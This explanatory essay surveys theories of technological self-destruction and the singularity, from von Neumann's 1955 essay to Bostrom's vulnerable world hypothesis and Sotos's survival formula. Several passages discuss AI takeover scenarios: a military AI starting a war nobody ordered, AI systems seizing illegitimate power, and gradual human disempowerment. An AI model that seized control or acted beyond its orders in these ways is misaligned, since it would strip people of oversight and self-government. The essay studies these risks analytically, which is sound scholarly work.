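# Technological self-destruction and the technological singularity as outcomes of powerful technology

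## What self-destruction and singularity mean

Technological self-destruction is the collapse or extinction of a civilisation through its own members' deliberate or careless use of technology. A technological singularity is a point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive technical change, so that humans can no longer predict or perhaps even control it. Writers on both ideas cite John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons, early computers and game theory. He described the danger of self-destruction in a 1955 essay, but his thoughts on a singularity survive only in one sentence that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote after von Neumann's death.

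### A world too small for its technology

Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine, argued that technical progress was running into a crisis because the world around it had become "undersized and underorganized". He thought that human reaction times and habits fix how long most undertakings take, so faster machines had mostly not shortened them. Cheaper energy and quicker communication had instead let people do larger things in the same time, and so firms, armies and states had grown.

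From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry had room to spread to new territory, and political units merged to match it. This expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology caused. By the 1940s the scale of operations was approaching the size of the earth, so expansion could no longer absorb them. The change was most visible in war. Von Neumann wrote that even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small in 1940 to take a major defeat without collapsing. He predicted that every nation would soon be as unstable in war as a state the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

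He concluded that the more useful a technique is, the more it can unsettle the world, so "its danger is intrinsic" rather than confined to any one invention. His favourite example was climate control, which he expected within a few decades. A thin layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field would make the ice reflect less sunlight and melt, altering the weather far away. The knowledge that lets a government calm hurricanes would also let it wage climatic warfare, just as the knowledge behind nuclear power can also be used to make nuclear weapons.

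This is why he dismissed bans. He argued that the parts of science are so closely connected that a government could permanently stop one branch only by stopping them all. Secrecy about military research gains perhaps five years. A ban would also have to hold everywhere, since anyone who broke it would gain an advantage, and a world authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the international problem had already been solved. He would have preferred an end to war, but he doubted that it would come, because the revulsion that followed the First World War had not lasted twenty years. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. He added that the human species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

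Von Neumann had a mixed record as a forecaster. Free energy and control of the climate did not arrive on his schedule. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, praised his predictions about the Second World War but recalled that after 1945 he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had relied too much on game theory. These errors are a good reason to distrust his sense of timing, but they count less against his claim that useful and destructive techniques are largely the same, because that claim does not depend on a date. His essay is entirely about what people do. In it, automation is a means of running factories and doing calculations, and no machine acts for itself.

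### One sentence about a singularity

In the obituary, Ulam also recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers quote this remark.

The wording is Ulam's. He put quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks one sentence earlier but not around this one, and he did not say who in the conversation chose the word "singularity". A typescript in the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), which Ulam mailed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, has the same sentence, so no editor turned a quotation into a summary. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that a Forbes article later gave the sentence as von Neumann's own and dated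 it to 1958, the year after he died.

The sentence also doesn't mention intelligent machines. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to spread the modern use of the word "singularity", remarked in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. The evidence is too weak to credit von Neumann with the idea that machines might take over. It shows at most that he discussed a limit beyond which the familiar course of human life could not continue, and that he or Ulam borrowed a mathematical word for it.

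### The terms

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without bound. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identifies at least three meanings people give the word when they apply it to technology. In the loose sense, ever faster technical change has consequences that nobody can predict, and Ulam's sentence fits this sense. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense, which Chalmers adopts, refers to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this mechanism in 1965.

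The strict sense is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that a machine needs two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can repeat the feat. The second design then takes one year, the third six months, and the first *n* designs together take

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years.

That sum never passes four years, no matter how many generations there are. After ten generations, which take just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Growth is this fast mainly because the machines speed up. If each generation still took two years, a 10% gain per generation would be ordinary exponential growth of about 5% a year, and intelligence would not become infinite at any date. Chalmers grants that infinite growth is physically impossible because energy is limited, but he thinks speed and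 intelligence might still go far beyond human levels before they reach the limit.

Chalmers uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for the same thing, but it is more useful to treat the explosion as one proposed mechanism and the singularity as the event it would cause. Machines could in principle pass human intelligence slowly, over many decades of ordinary research, and still leave humans unable to predict or steer what came next.

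Misuse is harmful use of a technology by people, as opposed to harm caused by actions that an autonomous system selects itself. It counts as part of self-destruction only when a civilisation collapses or dies out as a result. In a setback, which is milder, the civilisation loses technical progress but survives and could later recover what it lost.

Takeover is the lasting loss of humanity's control over its future to autonomous systems, whether sudden or gradual. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word more narrowly, for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. He excludes cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power or the world simply grows too complex for humans to shape. He distinguishes three kinds of loss: domination, in which machines hold illegitimate power over humans; incapacitation, in which humans can no longer feed themselves or build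 worthwhile lives; and disenfranchisement, in which the species loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Takeover in the broad sense always involves disenfranchisement, but it need not involve incapacitation, because people with no say in the future might still be well fed, well housed and content.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition descends from one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reproduces. Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" where others write of humanity, and the difference will matter below. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two examples that show why the term covers more than extinction: a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never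 rebuild an advanced civilisation, and an oppressive regime that uses technology to rule the whole world permanently. Humans would survive in both, but the loss could be about as bad as extinction.

The word "permanent" makes a catastrophe hard to identify soon after it happens. Greaves notes that if a dictatorship seized the world, someone living just afterwards could not be sure it would last, and so could not be sure that a catastrophe in this sense had taken place. The same is true of a ruined economy, because a setback and an irreversible collapse might look identical for the first fifty years.

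### Who acts, and what is left

Arguments about these outcomes often conflate the question of who acts, people or autonomous systems, with the question of what is left afterwards, which could be nothing, a damaged civilisation, or a working one that humans no longer control. Writers also easily blur these outcomes. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, for example, describes the outcome as "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". The phrase is correct, since extinct people have no power, but it puts extinction in the same category as survival under machine rule. Bales keeps the two separate but grants that a loss of human influence makes extinction more likely, because many decisions would no longer be made by people who care whether humanity survives.

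Four cases show how well the definitions hold up.

Suppose first that a person uses an AI system to design a pathogen and releases it. The person wanted the harm, so this is misuse, even if the system did nearly all of the technical work. Using AI does not make this a takeover or a singularity, and the system need not be more intelligent than its user. An outbreak that kills thousands would be a crime and a disaster, a worse one might cause a setback, and only one that brought down civilisation would count as self-destruction. The answer to "who acts?" changes if the person asked for something harmless and the system chose to make a pathogen to achieve it.

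A military AI that starts a war nobody ordered is hard to classify. It is not misuse, because no person chose the attack. But people built the system, armed it and connected it to the weapons, so if civilisation collapses, it does so through its members' careless use of technology, and that is self-destruction. It is largely true that, on this reasoning, every disaster that machines cause is self-destruction, because people always built the machines. But limiting self-destruction to harm that people intend would exclude accidents, which are a large part of what worries people about powerful weapons. It seems better to accept the overlap and to say in each case whether one means the decision to deploy the system or the decision to fire. The war is not a takeover either, unless the system stays in charge once the fighting ends.

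In another case, people lose control without being attacked. They let machines set prices, then manage companies, then draft laws, because the machines do each job better, and eventually they find that they cannot take the decisions back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue, in an abstract that appears in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, that small improvements in AI could bring this about "without any coordinated power-seeking", as machines become more competitive than humans in almost every role in society. Bales would not call this a takeover, since no system seizes control, but it meets the broader definition because the loss is lasting and autonomous systems end up in control. People make the decisions almost to the end, and a working civilisation remains. This case also complicates von Neumann's advice, because each handover might look like a small, correct decision to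 the person who makes it, yet together they could be a mistake.

If machines take control and run a flourishing world, that is a takeover by any definition, but whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whose prospects count. Greaves holds that if another kind of entity, including artificial intelligence, replaced humans as the dominant species, this "need not be a catastrophe" from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors were intelligent and sentient. She even allows for machines that feel nothing, if they go on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. Bostrom's 2002 definition is compatible with this view, because machines that humans built are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life too. A definition based on human extinction would make the outcome a catastrophe if humans had died out. If humans are alive and prospering, reasonable people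 will disagree about whether running their own affairs was part of what made their prospects worth having. Bales does not assume that every loss of human control is bad, and observes that it matters whether a cruel dictator or a democratic public loses control.

### Overlaps and gaps

The cases already count against the view that every civilisation that survives long enough meets either self-destruction or a singularity, but not both. The order of events makes that view even less plausible. A singularity could come first and supply the means of destruction. Chalmers lists an end to the human race, an arms race between warring machines and the power to destroy the planet among the possible dangers of a singularity. If people carelessly built and released machines that then killed everyone, both terms would apply to the same event. Destruction could also come first and prevent a singularity.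 Chalmers gives nuclear war as an example of something that might cut the process short.

Some futures involve neither self-destruction nor a singularity. Vinge described one in which computer hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate its design. Machines become very powerful but never "wake up", and people look back on the period as a golden age and also as the end of progress. Greaves describes a much darker possibility, a permanent world dictatorship. This is plainly an existential catastrophe, but humans would still be in charge and civilisation would survive, so it counts as neither.

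A singularity could go well. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among its possible benefits. Vinge thought extinction was one possible result, but he also imagined humans becoming their own successors. The definition leaves open whether the outcome is good or bad, since it requires that people can no longer predict technical change but includes the loss of control only as a "perhaps".

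An attack or an accident might halt a civilisation's technical progress for decades, through the damage itself or through the restrictions that follow, even if it killed far too few people to end the civilisation. Such a setback would also be neither self-destruction nor a singularity, and the civilisation would face both possibilities again once it recovered.

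## Whether an invention could make destruction likely by default

Von Neumann thought danger came with useful technology as a whole. Others have worried more narrowly about a single invention that would ruin almost any civilisation that made it. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Bertrand Russell arguably expressed an early version of this worry in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom stated the idea precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and classified the ways it could come true.

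### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom believes that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he attributes this to luck rather than good policy. Foreign inventions have destroyed civilisations, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas, but he knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own invention. The closest cases are local, such as Easter Island, whose people may have caused their own collapse by felling their forests.

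His formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
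- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" is a lower bar than the image of a black ball suggests. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Either would be far outside modern experience. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and in the Great Depression world output fell by 15% at most and mostly recovered within a few years. But a civilisation could suffer either and rebuild, which would be a terrible setback rather than self-destruction.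 Bostrom chose this bar because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government. He also mentions a stricter version in which the result is an existential catastrophe, but an argument for the weaker version may give little support to this stricter one.

He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be confident that it is false.

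### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but others would have found the method anyway. Explaining the danger to his colleagues would have spread the knowledge. A government could have closed the physics departments, but hundreds of idle physicists would have wondered why. In the optimistic scenario, governments confiscate glass and batteries after a few cities are destroyed, and execute people who keep them. In the pessimistic one, factions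 fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more, and the danger returns once their descendants relearn how to make glass.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The more damage one attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

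In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), only a few powerful actors have a destructive weapon, but they have strong reasons to use it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines a history in which submarines were easy to track, launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area. Whoever struck first would then have survived relatively unharmed. Even a government that wanted peace might have attacked, because it feared that its rival would attack out of the same fear.

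In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), many people each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up without any powerful actor. Bostrom's example is a planet that warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, with cheaper fossil fuels and no workable way to cool the climate. He also imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that saving less than 1% of income might tempt half the world.

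The last possibility is hidden physical danger (Type-0). In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into another form and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis could be wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

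Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which even well-coordinated people would have mistakenly gone ahead. If leaders know of a 1% risk and proceed because a rival might get there first, he blames their incentives and groups the case with first strikes. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could work this way, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful. A black ball can therefore be something other than a weapon and can cause harm without being misused.

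### The argument about individuals

The case for easy mass destruction has five steps:

1. Among the possible inventions is a cheap, easy way for one person or a small group to cause mass destruction.
2. If research continues, someone will find it, and the knowledge and materials will become widely available.
3. In a large population, some people would use it.
4. States cannot stop nearly all of them.
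5. Enough attacks will therefore succeed to devastate civilisation.

The claim that such an invention exists has the least support. Nothing guarantees that destruction will always be difficult, and nobody could have known before doing the physics that nuclear bombs would need rare materials. But this only shows that a black ball is conceivable. People have invented many things without finding one, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. This is weak evidence against black balls that cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record the failure. It is stronger evidence against devastation in Bostrom's sense, because most people would survive an event that killed 15% of humanity and would remember it.

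Knowledge does spread, as the second step assumes. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom reports that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Materials don't spread as easily. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no private group is believed to have ever had one. The argument works only for inventions whose ingredients are already widely available, or that people can make unnoticed.

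The third step is stronger than the phrase "apocalyptic residual" suggests, because nobody has to want the end of civilisation. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives. If hundreds of people independently destroyed one city each, the total damage would be devastating. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. The figure is a guess, but not a fanciful one, given that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

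As for the fourth step, every functioning state forbids murder, but none has eliminated it. States can tolerate these failures of policing because a murderer usually kills only a few people. If a single failure could destroy a city, the same policing would be inadequate.

### Nuclear arsenals as the real test

For decades, states have held enough nuclear weapons to devastate civilisation, so their record is the closest thing to a test of destruction by governments. Bostrom puts the peak at 70,000 warheads in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier, and all nine states were modernising their arsenals.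 According to the chapter's summary, the armed forces had deployed 4,012 warheads and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert. The total is more than four fifths below its peak and still falling, but the number in military stockpiles is no longer falling.

This history supports Bostrom's doubts about cooperation. Both superpowers knew they might destroy each other and could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons, but they achieved only limited disarmament. The world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. But states have also held these weapons for eighty years without a nuclear war and without a world government. Secure retaliatory forces gave them a reason to hold back, so a very destructive weapon held by states is not automatically a black ball.

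Scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought that the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability was always very low. Survival cannot settle the dispute, because even with a 1% risk every year, the chance of getting through eighty years would have been about 45%.

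Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, data processing and drones may make it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, especially small ones. Non-nuclear inventions could therefore make nuclear weapons far more dangerous, even after decades in which they were survivable.

### Four possible responses

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects the most obvious, ending all technological development, because it is unrealistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not justify making bombs easier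 to build.

Changing people's motives might help where only a few governments have the weapon. If the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a first-strike advantage would matter much less. Changing motives would do little about the threat from individuals. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. The number needed could fall anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, so halving the number of willing attackers probably wouldn't bring it below the number needed.

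That leaves policing and government. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

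Policing cannot stop a government from launching its own missiles, so first strikes and global warming call for strong global governance. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and van der Merwe explain that a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation could provide it, but do not say which is best. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk.

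Bostrom maintains that the hypothesis gives a real reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, in proportion to the chance that it is true. He warns that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days. But he does not recommend the panopticon, whose Orwellian name he chose on purpose, or judge whether such measures would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with partial steps, such as vetting laboratory staff and tracking dangerous equipment. By his own account he writes almost nothing about the downsides, because he considers them well known. The paper therefore gives a reason for creating these powers without weighing it against the downsides, so it can't settle whether anyone should create them.

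### Could anyone see a black ball coming?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn model's assumption that every invention is a surprise. He argues that technology has a structure, because engineers develop each technique step by step from neighbouring ones. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies, much as strategy games do with their "tech trees", so that people can identify the dangerous ones, the urn's black balls, and avoid developing them. He compares the problem to a broken car whose owner doesn't know which of its thousands of parts has failed. The owner takes it to a mechanic, who knows roughly how the parts fit together, rather than scrapping it or demanding constant monitoring of every part.

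Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and elastic bands that pull other balls out with them. His policy of slowing dangerous technologies depends on someone being able to recognise them in advance. But the elastic bands also limit how much the map would help. If useful and destructive techniques are as closely connected as von Neumann believed, a researcher who knew exactly where a black ball lay might still be unable to avoid it without giving up many white ones.

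Szilard's story shows how much foresight can achieve. Ćirković points out that Szilard was inspired by a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that predicted nuclear warfare. But Rutherford, one of the greatest nuclear physicists, was still dismissing atomic energy in 1933, so it would have been hard to know at the time whether to believe the novelist or the physicist. When the American government came to believe the warning, it built the bomb. A published survey of dangerous technologies could likewise lead people to build them, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

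Ćirković expects critics to call the map impossibly complex, and replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. That is fair, but the map would also have to be nearly complete, because one missing black ball would be enough to make destruction likely.

### Whether defences would arrive in time

A dangerous invention matters less if a defence comes soon after it. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. Easy nukes would open one, and it would close when people could affordably prevent nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lost the ability to cause them. Even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order in which they arrive still matters. If a weapon carries a significant risk in each month before its defence exists, delaying the weapon by a month without delaying its defence lowers the total risk.

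He does not show that weapons generally outpace defences. He suspects that there may never be a protective technology against nuclear weapons, but missile submarines reduced the danger by making an attack pointless, even though they did not stop any warheads. That remedy works on governments that want to survive, but it would not deter a person who is willing to die. Individuals are therefore the harder case, and the outcome depends on practical details such as how quickly a vaccine could be developed for a new pathogen.

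Bostrom has the logical advantage, because devastation requires only one occasion when neither a timely defence nor good luck prevents it. But he has this advantage partly because his hypothesis is so hard to refute. It concerns what will happen "at some point", so no number of successful defences could prove that the next one will not come too late.

### Collapse without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that civilisation could be vulnerable even if the urn contained no black ball. Technologies that are individually harmless (white balls) or moderately harmful (grey balls) might accumulate until the systems built from them became so fragile that one shock could cause civilisation to collapse.

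His basic model is a system that fails whenever any of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ).

If a system needs every part to work, and each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has an almost 10% chance of failing with ten parts and a 63% chance with a hundred. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, with a modern one that relies on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. The old farm could borrow from its neighbours, but a modern farm's neighbours may depend on the same servers. After the 2011 tsunami, car makers learned that their suppliers of metallic paint had all been buying pigment from one Japanese factory.

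Manheim thinks such failures can become a collapse only if three further conditions hold. People must be unable to return to simpler systems, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and one failure must spread to other systems or strike many at once. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it has little reason to prevent this and spends too little on protecting everyone else. Moderate spending on safety could even make matters worse, because it makes failures rarer and lets larger, more tightly connected systems grow between them.

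The evidence shows that hidden dependencies are common, but not that they could end a civilisation. The paint shortage and software outages that Manheim describes caused limited disruption. His formula also does not account for substitutes, and he grants that engineers have designed computer networks to survive the loss of components. He acknowledges assuming that people will keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, that resources will never become abundant enough to make spare capacity cheap, and that weak points will stay hard to find. These assumptions would all have to hold indefinitely for collapse to approach certainty, as he proposes. It is easier to accept the more modest conclusion that a given war or attack will do more damage the more tightly people's food, power and communications depend on each other.

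Policing and better motives would not remove this danger, because it can arise without anyone intending harm. Manheim recommends research into technologies that make systems more resilient, and he thinks global governance and some restrictions on technology could help.

### Whether total surveillance would be a catastrophe

Surveillance would not solve Manheim's problem and could create a new one. Bostrom acknowledges that it might protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Greaves's example of a permanent, oppressive world regime is an existential catastrophe by definition, while the deaths of 15% of humanity would not necessarily be one, so people trying to prevent such devastation could accept a risk of something worse. Bostrom's lower bar makes sense when prevention means giving up some privacy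 or national sovereignty. If it also means a serious chance of permanent dictatorship, only the stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the alternative is also an existential catastrophe, looks strong enough to justify taking that risk.

He answers that refusing to prepare carries the same danger. Frightened governments might build a far worse system after the first attacks, whereas a careful project begun in calm times could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the data. He admits that even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not say how likely the safeguards are to work.

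Ćirković adds that surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. As surveillance and policing grow more oppressive, they might radicalise more people, and governments would then feel they needed still more surveillance. A character in a novel is poor evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković gives no measure of it. A perfect system could intercept the extra attackers, but Bostrom estimates that it would take many years to build. During those years, people would already have reason to resent the system, and a determined attacker could still get past it.

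## How the risk grows with the number of people who could cause it

Bostrom's case for easy mass destruction depends on how many people could carry out a devastating attack and how likely each of them is to do it. He guessed at both but did not turn the guesses into a risk per year. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a simple formula for doing so. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to know how long a civilisation keeps the ability to communicate across interstellar space. He counts a civilisation as ended when it loses that ability, but notes that the formula works equally well for extinction, as long as the end point stays the same throughout.

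### The survival formula

The model uses two numbers. E is the number of actors (people, groups or governments) who control some means of ending civilisation. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. P includes accidents as well as malice, since Sotos lists ineptitude and badly designed equipment among the causes, along with hatred and greed.

A single actor gets through a year without ending civilisation with probability 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and civilisation survives for *y* years with probability

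C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median survival time is the value of *y* at which this equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln(½) / (E ln(1 − P)), and because ln(1 − P) is very close to −P when P is small,

median ≈ 0.7 / (EP).

The product EP is approximately the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The mean survival time is about 1/(EP), which is somewhat longer than the median because a few civilisations last a very long time.

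Suppose 10,000 people could end civilisation and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year. The hazard rate is then one in a thousand per year, and the median time to catastrophe is about 700 years. The cumulative risk, however, reaches 1% after ten years and 5% after 51. Sotos thinks governments should plan around these lower thresholds, because the number of people with this ability, or the chance that each uses it, could rise sharply long before the median date. He suggests comparing the time to a 1% risk with the time needed to develop a defence.

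Because only the product matters, a few dangerous actors can be as great a threat as many fairly safe ones. Two leaders who each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a final nuclear war produce the same hazard rate as 100,000 people who each have a one-in-ten-million chance. Sotos estimates that E is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Even then, for the median lifetime to reach a thousand years, each leader's yearly chance must stay below 0.035%.

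### Putting numbers on E and P

To estimate how large E might become, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for work on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. After removing letters, news items and similar pieces, he had 585,004 articles with 1,555,661 different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. He used these figures as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit a civilisation-ending genetic technique if someone discovered one.

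The proxy is generous because some authors publish under several names, others may have contributed only the statistics, and Sotos grants that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. By his definition, an actor counts towards E only if they can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, so the many people who know roughly how a nuclear bomb works do not count. The search counts people with relevant training, most of whom might never meet that definition.

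Still, it shows how far E could rise. If all 180,000 regular authors had the means, and P stayed at one in ten million, the median would fall to 39 years. To keep it at a thousand years, P would have to be below about one in 260 million. Sotos also imagines a future in which 200,000 hospitals employ a million people to write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses, mostly to treat cancer. If each of those people could end civilisation, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk under 1% per decade. He thinks human nature may make that impossible.

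Sotos has no comparable data for P, so the example assumes one in ten million. Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million could not be deterred allows a rough comparison. If one capable person in a million would attack at some point in a fifty-year adult life, P would be about one in fifty million per year, a fifth of Sotos's figure. With 10,000 capable people, the median would then be about 3,500 years. Neither value of P is based on counted cases, and a tenfold error in P changes the median tenfold.

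Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already argued that any species able to travel in space will soon work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when an individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Cooper's model, as Sotos summarises it, a population of ten billion grows by 2% a year, and each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. Extinction, which Cooper defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, takes 8,000 years on average.

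With the same E and P, Sotos's formula gives a median of about six hours. The results differ so much because one attack always ends civilisation in Sotos's model, while in Cooper's it kills about half of the people still alive. If Sotos's summary is right, Cooper's 8,000 years is how long the species lasts, and civilisation would collapse near the start of that period. Ten billion people with that value of P would start attacking at a rate of about a thousand attacks a year, or one every nine hours. Each attack would roughly halve the population and therefore the rate, so about ten attacks would take place in the first year and leave some ten million people alive. Attacks would keep getting rarer until population growth balanced the deaths at a few hundred thousand people.

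### When the number of actors grows

A constant E is hard to believe if technology keeps getting cheaper. To allow for growth, Sotos measures a civilisation's exposure in actor-years, so that ten actors over five years count the same as fifty actors over one. With constant E, exposure after *y* years is Ey. If the number of actors instead starts at E and grows continuously at rate *r*, exposure is

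E(e^(ry) − 1) / r.

Setting the two exposures equal gives a conversion. A level of risk that a civilisation with constant E would reach after *L* years arrives, when E grows, after

ln(1 + rL) / r years.

The table applies this formula to the example of 10,000 people and a one-in-ten-million chance each.

| Growth in E | Years to a 1% risk | Years to a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 693 |
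| 1% a year | 9.6 | 207 |
| 2% a year | 9.2 | 135 |
| 10% a year | 7.0 | 43 |
| Doubling every two years | 4.3 | 16 |

Slow growth in E has little effect on the risk in the first decade but greatly shortens the median survival time. If E doubles every two years, the median falls from 693 years to about 16.

Sotos leaves growth out of his main model because exponential growth soon produces absurd numbers. Starting from 10,000 and doubling every two years, E would exceed the world's population in about 39 years. The median comes well before that, but E at that point is already 2.4 million, more than the number of author names in his PubMed search. Growth this fast would therefore have to bring in people far outside today's profession. If E stopped growing at 180,000, the median would be about 44 years.

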